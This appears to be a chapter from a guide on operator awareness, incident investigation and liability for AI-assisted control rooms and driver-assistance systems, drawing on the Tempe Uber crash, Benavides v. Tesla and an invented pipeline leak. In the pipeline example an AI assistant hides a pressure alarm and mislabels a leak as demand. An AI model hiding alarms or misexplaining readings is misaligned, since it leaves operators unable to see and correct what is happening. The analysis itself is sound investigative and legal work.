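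On a live console, the software should hold such questions back while an alarm is active. A single answer means little because half of all guesses will be right, but a steady decline in scores over several months would be a reason to schedule a test sooner. The questions may also keep operators more engaged, which helps on shift, but the scores then come from operators who expect to be questioned.

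### Do the tests disturb the task, and do the results transfer?

Some researchers object that a freeze changes the awareness it is supposed to measure. The questions reveal which readings the assessors care about, and operators may watch those more closely afterwards. Moens and colleagues consider this unsettled. In their review, none of the 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT harmed performance or workload found that it did, while 6 of 15 found harm from SPAM. But small studies can miss a real effect, and Bakdash and colleagues object that Endsley's analysis treated non-significant results as no effect here too. An employer can check by giving some operators the same scenario without freezes and comparing how the two groups handle the leak.

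Another concern is that SAGAT may measure memory rather than awareness, because it hides the screens. Endsley's analysis found no sign that it depends heavily on memory, but a test can still be unfair if it asks for exact figures that operators don't need to remember. The nuclear questionnaire avoided this by asking for trends and broad ranges. For the pipeline, an operator should know that the pressure is between 55 and 57 bar and falling, but can look up the exact figure.

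Most studies of awareness take place in simulators, and it is hard to tell whether their results hold in real work. According to one review that Moens and colleagues cite, drivers reacted faster on real roads than in simulators, so a simulator can make people look worse than they are. In a control room, an exercise probably makes operators look better than they are, because they know that something is about to go wrong. A failed exercise is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. The employer can use its own logs to measure the gap. If operators need four minutes to explain a falling pressure in the simulator but nine on shift, the employer should plan for nine.

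## Investigating an incident: what the operator knew and could have known

After an incident, investigators have to work out what the operator knew at each moment, what the operator could have known, and why the two differed. Because they know the outcome, investigators can easily mistake information that existed somewhere for information the operator had.

### The procedure

Investigators should preserve the evidence first, because some of an AI assistant's records can disappear within days. They need its inputs as they arrived, because a control system may fill in late readings afterwards and make the data look complete. They also need its outputs, including everything it hid, and the exact version in use: the model, the developer's written instructions to it, the alarm thresholds and any settings the operator had changed. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the next update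 may replace it, so the contract should let the employer demand a frozen copy. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a serious case. Findings about a fatal crash in March 2018 were still emerging in November 2019, twenty months later (Fortune, 2019).

If investigators have a frozen copy of the assistant, they can rerun the same inputs many times to account for the variation in a language model's output. If the assistant gives the same wrong explanation in 96 of 100 runs, almost any operator on duty would have seen it. If it does so in only 3, this operator was unlucky, and a developer who gets the right answer in a single rerun has shown very little.

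Investigators then build a timeline that shows the process, the assistant and the operator side by side on one clock. Each entry should give the time the information reached the control room, which may be much later than the event. Investigators should record the operator's account before showing them the timeline, because afterwards the operator will struggle to separate what they remember from what they have just learned.

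Investigators then sort the information by how easily the operator could have obtained it. Some was on the screen, some was one click away, some had been hidden by the assistant, and some was known only to a field crew or stored in another database. It is fair to say the operator could have known what was on the screen, but not the information in the last group.

To judge whether the operator had enough time, investigators compare the time available between a warning and the last useful moment to act with the recovery time measured in exercises. They should measure the available time twice, once from the alert and once from the first sign the operator could have noticed. Recovery times in exercises are probably shorter than in real incidents. Johnsen and Park (2025) observe in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people in a real crisis can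 take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly.

Finally, investigators find out what other operators do in the same position. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe how the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic factors behind the imprecision. An investigator who looks at only one operator can likewise blame that person for an error with systematic causes. European aviation law includes a similar comparison in its principle of just culture, which protects staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training but does not tolerate gross negligence.

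Johnsen and Park treat "human error" as the starting point of the analysis. The investigation methods they draw on then cover the barriers that should have caught the problem, the organisation's decisions and the regulator's supervision.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel was responsible for watching the road and the software and for taking over in an emergency.

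The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had unusually good records. The car logged what its sensors detected, a camera faced the driver, and Uber supplied a recording of everything her tablet had displayed. Uber was supplying evidence about itself, but investigators could check its data on the car's movements against Volvo's own recorders.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
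|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor detects an unknown object and treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
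| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel; the car is travelling at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres. During that second, the car did not alert the driver.

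A rough calculation shows that the alert came much too late for the driver to stop. At 44 mph, with the braking the Tempe police thought possible on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react (an assumed figure), she had to start reacting about 2.6 seconds before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and even an alert at 1.2 seconds would have been too late.

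Volvo's collision-avoidance system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In a simulation that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Its automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Without those systems, avoiding the collision depended on what the driver saw. On the dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, which by the rough calculation is too late to stop. But NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour on later nights and found that people could see much better than the video suggests. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. An investigator who relied on the video alone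 might have wrongly cleared the driver.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred without incident on the same road, about 23 minutes before the crash.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software, and the driver later faced a criminal case. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all consequences of an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so a company testing unfinished software should have expected it. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times,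 and a familiar route does little to hold a driver's attention.

Uber had removed the second person from its test cars less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise still used two, according to Fortune. The NTSB found that this added to the remaining driver's work and took away a safeguard. Uber could also check how its drivers behaved, but rarely did. It therefore could hardly have known whether this driver was unusual. Knowing this would have helped investigators separate one person's conduct from a predictable result of the job. Uber later went back to two people per car and began monitoring their attention in real time.

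### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

The NTSB could show where the Tempe driver was looking. Investigators often have much less evidence, and they may then write that the operator "lost situation awareness". Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, objects that this is "nothing more than a post hoc judgment". Investigators compare what they know now with what the operator apparently knew then, and call the difference a loss of situation awareness. Because any accident leaves such a difference, they can always reach this finding.

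Investigators then start to treat the name "loss of situation awareness" as a cause. Dekker cites a circular argument that the psychologist John Flach had described years earlier, in which investigators attribute the loss of awareness to complacency and infer the complacency from the loss of awareness. Dekker accuses the NTSB of this reasoning in its report on a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in which a crew took off from the wrong runway and 49 people died. In 1996, 85% of the reports from Australia's transport safety investigators referred to a loss of situation awareness.

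Dekker's greater worry is that the description becomes an accusation. In one criminal trial, prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. Dekker also imagines a lawyer who gets a doctor to agree that good care requires accurate situation awareness, then asks whether the doctor knew that a combination of drugs had harmed the patient 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor did not know, and probably could not have known, but has already agreed to the standard. Dekker does accept, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Human and other factors*, that crews should learn and practise situation awareness, but objects to using its absence as an explanation.

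According to *Situation awareness*, Carsten and Vanderhaegen's (2015) editorial introducing the exchange, Endsley replies that the concept is valid, has a theory behind it, and helps diagnose how to improve a system's design, so using it does not imply blaming the operator. In a separate review, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley attributes the criticisms of the three-level model to misreadings of it. As Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* explains, Endsley uses "situation awareness" for a person's state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process of acquiring it. Investigators can therefore first establish what the operator did not know, and then ask what prevented them from finding out.

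Endsley's defence is convincing for experiments. A freeze probe records what people know before anyone sees how the scenario ends, so a low score cannot be a judgment in hindsight. But operators are not probed this way just before a real accident. An investigator who uses the term "situation awareness" without comparable evidence is doing what Dekker describes.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue in *Broken components versus broken systems* that systems lose situation awareness and individuals do not. Their example is a 2007 collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, where a truck hit a passenger train and 11 people died. The official investigators found that the driver had not responded in time to the warning lights, "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged the driver, and a jury acquitted him. He had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train.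 Physical features hid the approaching train, reports of earlier near misses had not reached everyone who needed them, and a risk assessment had not raised enough concern to speed up the installation of barriers.

Saying that the system lost awareness can be as circular as saying that the driver did, because both restate the accident unless someone shows where information stopped being passed on. Salmon and colleagues show this for Kerang by tracing which people and devices held which information and which links between them failed. This tracing is useful even if one doesn't accept that a system can be aware of anything.

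### Evidence that breaks the circle

A finding about the operator's awareness can avoid circularity if it rests on evidence that would look the same had the accident not happened. Four kinds are useful:

- **A standard from before the event.** If the employer had already written down what the operator must know and by when, the investigators cannot choose the missing item to fit the outcome.
- **Traces from the time.** Phone calls, notes, forecasts and the pages the operator opened show what they believed before they knew the ending. The Tempe camera footage is evidence of this kind, and would have shown the same glances if nobody had been crossing the road.
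- **A replay for people who don't know the ending.** Other operators work through the same screens, mixed with harmless cases so that they do not expect a disaster.
- **A check on consequences.** Investigators ask what the operator would have done with the missing knowledge, and whether it would have changed anything.

The evidence must also be able to clear the operator, for example by showing that they understood the situation but had no authority to act. When it does support a finding that the operator "lost situation awareness", investigators can usually replace that phrase with a plainer sentence, such as "From minute 2 to minute 11 the operator believed that demand was rising, because the assistant had given that explanation." Other people can then check the belief, the period and the reason.

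### A worked incident on the invented pipeline

Suppose a leak opens in the invented pipeline at minute 0. As in the earlier example, the pressure starts at 60 bar and falls by half a bar a minute. The employer has kept the console operator responsible for issuing work permits, and a field crew is waiting for one.

| Minute | Pressure | Control system and assistant | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 bar | Leak begins | Starts filling in the permit |
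| 2 | 59 bar | Assistant labels the fall "rising demand" | Sees the label and carries on |
| 6 | 57 bar | Control system raises a falling-pressure alarm; assistant hides it | On the phone to the crew |
| 11 | 54.5 bar | Assistant warns of a possible leak | Opens the trend display |
| 15 | 52.5 bar | Gas ignites | Checking the flow meters |
| 17 | 51.5 bar | | Orders the valves closed and calls the emergency services |

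In exercises, operators took 6 minutes on average to go from a warning to the right action. The alert at minute 11 left 4 minutes to act, so it came 2 minutes too late for a typical operator. This operator took exactly 6 minutes, and nothing in the record after minute 11 suggests poor performance.

But the trend display was working throughout, one click away behind the permit form. Ignition came at minute 15, and acting took 6 minutes, so an operator who noticed the fall by minute 9 could have acted in time. The hidden alarm at minute 6 would have left 9 minutes, a thin margin of 3. Even with the alarm, an operator who needed the 10 minutes that Johnsen and Park describe would have finished at minute 16, one minute after ignition.

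Investigators can use the logs to check whether the work allowed the operator to look at the available information before concluding that the operator failed to look. Suppose that over the previous six months the assistant attributed 110 pressure falls to demand, correctly each time. Operators checked the trend display within nine minutes in 41 of the 50 cases where they had no permit open, but in only 11 of the 60 cases (18%) where they did. With 60 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%, which is still low.

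About four operators in five, given the same label and the same form, would have done what this one did. All 110 falls were harmless, so knowledge of the fire cannot have influenced the count. However, most of those falls were probably gentler than this one, and a steep line might draw more attention. A replay in the simulator, with the permit and the steep fall, would show whether it does. If operators had checked in 55 of the 60 cases, the investigators would have a reason to look at this operator's fatigue, training and habits.

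Earlier awareness would probably not have prevented the fire. If the operator had responded to an alarm at minute 6 and given the order to close the valves at minute 12, the valves, which take 12 minutes to close, would have closed at minute 24, and gas would still have been escaping at minute 15, when the leak ignited. However, the emergency services would have had 3 minutes' notice to clear a nearby road, instead of hearing 2 minutes after the fire began, and the valves would have cut off the gas 5 minutes sooner. The investigators can say that the operator's mistaken belief delayed the response, but not that it caused the fire.

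The investigators still have to explain why the assistant applied the wrong label. If the flow meters showed more gas entering the segment than leaving it, and the assistant received those readings, investigators can test the frozen copy of the assistant to see whether it regularly ignores them. If it never received them, the fault lies in the connection. Either way, the other operators will see the same wrong label on the next leak, so the employer should stop the assistant from hiding pressure alarms without waiting for the investigation to finish.

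### An unsettled case: the school in Minab

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that American missiles hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, and killed 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* recounts that an intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Salmon and colleagues traced the same kind of broken link at Kerang.

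Press accounts of the Pentagon's internal inquiry add several other causes. Staff at US Central Command relied heavily on Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes, and expected it to flag outdated information. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had helped cut hours of preparation to minutes, and that nobody from the teams that assess the risk to civilians reviewed the site. It also reports Palantir's reply that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Palantir has since added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target.

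Most of these accounts repeat one Bloomberg report based on unnamed officials, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but that leaves open what the person knew. To judge whether staff relied too much on Maven, investigators would need to establish what it displayed about the age of the intelligence, how long staff had to check that intelligence, and whether anyone had told them that the software did not check it. The inquiry began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence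 review into Iran school strike*, and EconoTimes still described it as unpublished on 23 October.

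## Apportioning liability among operator, employer and developer

After investigators learn why the operator lacked a piece of information, a court may still have to decide who pays the injured. Lawyers can bring claims over the same accident on several legal grounds, and the operator's awareness matters for a different reason under each.

| Route | Who answers | What the claimant or prosecutor has to show | Why awareness matters |
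|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Operator, employer or developer | They owed the injured person reasonable care, took less than that, and so caused the harm | The court asks what a reasonable operator would have noticed, and what a reasonable employer would have done to make noticing possible |
| Employer's liability for staff | Employer | An employee was negligent while doing their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong | If the operator should have known, the employer pays |
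| Product defect | Developer | The product was less safe than it should have been, and this caused the harm | A design that makes lapses likely may itself be the defect |
| Criminal charge | Usually an individual, sometimes a company | Serious fault, such as recklessness or gross negligence, beyond reasonable doubt | An ordinary lapse should not be enough |

When several people contributed to an accident, most American courts use comparative fault, in which the jury assigns each a percentage of the fault without a set formula. A claimant's own percentage reduces their compensation, and in most states a claimant who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share, some let the claimant collect the full award from any one defendant, and many combine the two rules.

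### A written requirement as evidence

A claimant's lawyer could use the invented pipeline's leak requirement against the operator. If the logs show that the operator could not have named the affected segment within five minutes, the operator did not meet the employer's requirement. US courts normally treat such a rule as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but not as conclusive, since a company may require more of its staff than the law does.

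The operator's lawyer can use the same document. Suppose the employer's tests a year before the fire had shown that operators did badly on projection with the assistant running, and the employer changed nothing. The employer then knew that its operators would probably fail the requirement in the conditions it had created. The logs also suggest that failure was likely, since operators with a permit open seldom looked at the trend display. If almost nobody could meet the requirement, failing it is poor evidence against the operator who happened to be on shift but good evidence against whoever set the work. It is also good evidence against the developer if the developer knew of the requirement and still let the assistant hide the alarm.

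An employer would be unwise to avoid written records and testing, even if a cautious company lawyer advised it. If its safety case counts the operator as a safeguard, it would have to explain in court why it never checked whether that safeguard worked, and the NTSB criticised Uber for the same failure to check its drivers. American federal courts also do not accept a safety fix made after an accident as proof of negligence or defect, so an employer that changes the assistant the day after a fire to stop it hiding pressure alarms is not admitting fault, although this rule does not protect test results from before the fire.

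### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented recent case, about Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot, depended on records of this kind. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and holds its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road.

On 25 April 2019 a man was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

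The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before trial. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car neither sounded an alert nor braked. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert, which the driver could not see because he was looking at the floor. Even a driver who was looking at the screen and took 1.5 seconds to react would have had less than a fifth of a second left to brake.

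The driver admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at 62 mph. He also testified that he knew he had to react to a stop sign, even with Autopilot on. Yet he had believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He lost awareness of the road by looking away, but he had also been wrong about what Autopilot would do for as long as he had owned the car, and the plaintiffs centred their case on that second mistake.

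Several facts supported the case against Tesla over the Card Sound Road crash. The owner's manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on anywhere, including on Card Sound Road. A Tesla commercial had stated that the person in the driver's seat was only there for legal reasons, though no evidence showed that the driver in the crash had seen it. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. The federal road-safety regulator later found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive.

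Both sides could use the car's log. In three months of ownership, the driver had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many less than ten minutes apart. He would often pull over, put the car in park and then back in drive, and continue using Autopilot. On the last trip he already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have given him another. Tesla took the log as evidence that he ignored every warning, while the plaintiffs took it as evidence that the company had recorded 23 instances of misuse and had neither retrained him nor seriously restricted his use of the feature.

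The hardest question was whether a better design would have changed the outcome. The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped the driver from accelerating, and that he might have been fumbling for his phone in any car. Other drivers run the stop sign at that junction without Autopilot. But Cummings thought that a remedy Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because it would have suspended the driver from Autopilot that day. Her argument assumes that people behave differently when they know the car is not steering for them. The complacency experiments make this plausible in general, but they cannot establish that this driver would have behaved differently that evening.

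In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide the claims of defective design and failure to warn. She also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025).

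On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so he will not pay his 67%, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). The judgment therefore does not cover his share, about $86 million, though the settlement may have covered some of it.

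The victims' position as bystanders mattered a great deal, because a bystander has no share of the fault that could reduce the claim. In most fatal Autopilot crashes the person killed is the driver, and Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that a driver found 67% responsible would collect nothing in most states. The same law school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

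### The arguments on appeal

Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside. She refused in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

Tesla's main argument, which it had already made in its motion to the trial judge (Tesla, 2025), is that the driver was the only cause. It says he was speeding, looking at the floor and pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have overridden him. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that the three features the plaintiffs said were missing were not industry custom: a block on using Autopilot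 on unsuitable roads, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for objects outside the lane. The last of these could make a car brake for phantom hazards and cause a crash behind it. The Chamber also warns that a company that adds one safety feature will face claims for not adding the next.

The family replies that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability rewards companies for building safer products (*Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

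The state-of-the-art argument is stronger against some of the plaintiffs' complaints than against others. If no carmaker could reliably brake for a vehicle parked off the road, it is hard to call the lack of that function a defect. But Tesla needed no new sensor to know that one customer had received 23 strikeouts, because it already had the count. The open question is what a reasonable company would have done with that information.

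The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns against large awards, argues that Florida allows them in car-defect cases only for conduct close to manslaughter, and that a Florida appeals court rejected them on similar evidence about Autopilot in 2025. Tesla also invokes a state cap of three times the compensatory damages, which it would calculate after reducing those damages for the driver's fault. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

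| If the appeals court | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| Upholds everything | $242.6 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170.4 million |
| Limits them to the same amount as that share | $85.2 million |
| Strikes them out | $42.6 million |
| Finds that Tesla was not liable | Nothing |

Tesla's appeal was still pending in November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on the company's latest filing. Even the outcome in the fourth line of the table would leave in place a ruling that a company can share liability for an accident its customer admits causing.

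### The safety driver in Tempe

Prosecutors divided responsibility very differently after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In March 2019 the Arizona prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

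The operator at the wheel got a criminal record, and Uber paid an undisclosed sum. A civil court applying comparative fault could have considered the failings at Uber that the NTSB listed as contributing factors. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and carelessness spread across a company's planning is much harder to prosecute than that of an operator filmed looking at a phone.

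### The European Union's directive on defective products

A bystander in the European Union would be in a better position than the Benavides family because, under Article 13 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a defect in the product helped to cause the injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the others responsible under national law. On the Benavides jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, though European courts usually award much less for such injuries. The victim's own fault can still reduce or defeat the claim.

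The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, however the customer accesses it, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. An assistant that an employer bought before that date stays under the 1985 rules, which do not settle whether software counts as a product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the European Union's explanatory recitals, that use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine user losing concentration. The recitals also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer could hardly defend the invented pipeline's assistant by citing a line in its manual that tells operators to stay alert. A driver who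 restarts Autopilot after 23 strikeouts is a harder case. His behaviour is foreseeable, because the car has recorded it, but a court might well call it unreasonable.

If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. An alarm assistant is such a product, but a single missed leak should not prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect an assistant to catch every leak.

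The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 lists situations in which the court presumes a defect instead, unless the developer rebuts the presumption:

- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.
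- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The disclosure rule would have mattered in Benavides. According to LAist, the plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to recover crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having, though Tesla stresses that the judge found no bad faith. The presumption about safety rules may matter most for control rooms. Once the AI Act's duties on human oversight apply, a court may presume a defect if a developer's high-risk assistant did not let the operator follow what it was doing.

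The directive covers only part of a case like the pipeline. It compensates people for death, injury and damage to private property, but it does not cover property used only for business, so the employer could not claim under it for its own wrecked compressor. An employer that merely uses a defective assistant badly is not liable under the directive, though it may be under national negligence law. But an employer counts as a manufacturer if it builds its own assistant, or if it substantially modifies one without the developer's consent and then puts it into service. Someone in the control room who rewrites the assistant's instructions so that it hides more alarms could make the company a manufacturer without anyone noticing.

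### Immunity for the person in charge in the United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the human. It creates the role of user-in-charge, a person who is in position to control a self-driving car but is not driving it. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, that person commits no offence through the way the car drives, and the company behind the feature answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge is still responsible for things like insurance and the car's condition.

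The immunity ends after a handover. The car must demand that the person take over and give them enough time to do it, and they become responsible as an ordinary driver only when that time runs out. A regulator therefore has to decide in advance how long a person needs to regain awareness.

A similar rule would have cleared the operator of the invented pipeline, who acted on the assistant's warning in exactly the average recovery time, but no control-room law works this way. Even on the road, the British rule protects drivers only against criminal charges for driving and does not decide who compensates the victims. Under an earlier Act of 2018, the car's insurer pays them first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The protection also covers only cars that a regulator has authorised as self-driving, so a driver using Autopilot as it was in 2019 would have had none. In 2025 the government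 planned to bring the Act containing this protection fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names the outcome that the British Act tries to prevent. Like the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, an operator who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by absorbing the blame, despite having had limited control over what the system did. Elish's main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the crew's mistakes and gave less weight to the confusing displays and automation that had shaped them.

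Calling something a moral crumple zone means claiming that the operator gets the blame and had too little control to deserve it. People who use the phrase often show only that the operator was blamed. In Tempe the safety driver was blamed, but she had chosen to watch a show and would probably have had time to act if she had not. The Benavides driver had 11 seconds of clear road, so the 67% of the fault assigned to him is weak evidence of a crumple zone, and the $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla is evidence against one. The operator of the invented pipeline fits Elish's idea much better, because the operator was busy with a permit that the employer had assigned and was reading an explanation that the assistant had got wrong.

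In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be too lenient with faulty automation, and suggested that regulators set the standards instead.

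Elish would expect this pattern, and the 67% in Benavides is consistent with it. But the experiments in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that people blamed the automation and its makers more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed a human for a similar crash the human caused. The two findings are compatible because Liu and Du compared crashes with a single culprit. When the assistant hides the alarm and the operator also fails to look, the shared-mistake result is the relevant one.

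Mock-juror studies of medical cases are closer to control-room work, because a professional receives advice from a machine and then decides. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection.

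Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of comparisons in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. About 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that an AI system had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had flagged it.

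| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Many more participants held it against the radiologist when the AI had found the problem. When the AI had also missed it, slightly fewer did so than when there was no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Telling participants how often such systems are wrong tended to help the radiologist.

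An assistant that shares the operator's mistake gives the operator almost no protection from liability, while one that was right makes the operator look more at fault than if there had been no assistant. Both problems affect the pipeline operator, because the assistant first explained the pressure fall wrongly and then issued a correct warning at minute 11. An assistant that raises ten false flags for every true one also leaves a record of correct warnings that operators dismissed. An opposing lawyer can show the jury only the true flag, so the operator's lawyer has to present the ten false ones.

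The participants in these experiments each read a short description and answered alone. The Benavides jury heard witnesses, deliberated together, and learned about the company's advertising, records and other crashes. A one-page vignette leaves out most of the evidence that shifts responsibility from the operator to the employer or developer. The experiments may therefore predict public reaction, or the pressure to settle early, better than they predict verdicts after a full trial.

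### Who should carry the duty

Several proposals would put a clearer duty on the organisations. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to help victims who sue over negligence. Courts could have presumed that an employer's failure to monitor a high-risk system, or to follow the developer's instructions, caused the system's harmful output, unless the employer proved otherwise. This would have filled the gap that the directive on defective products leaves for employers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

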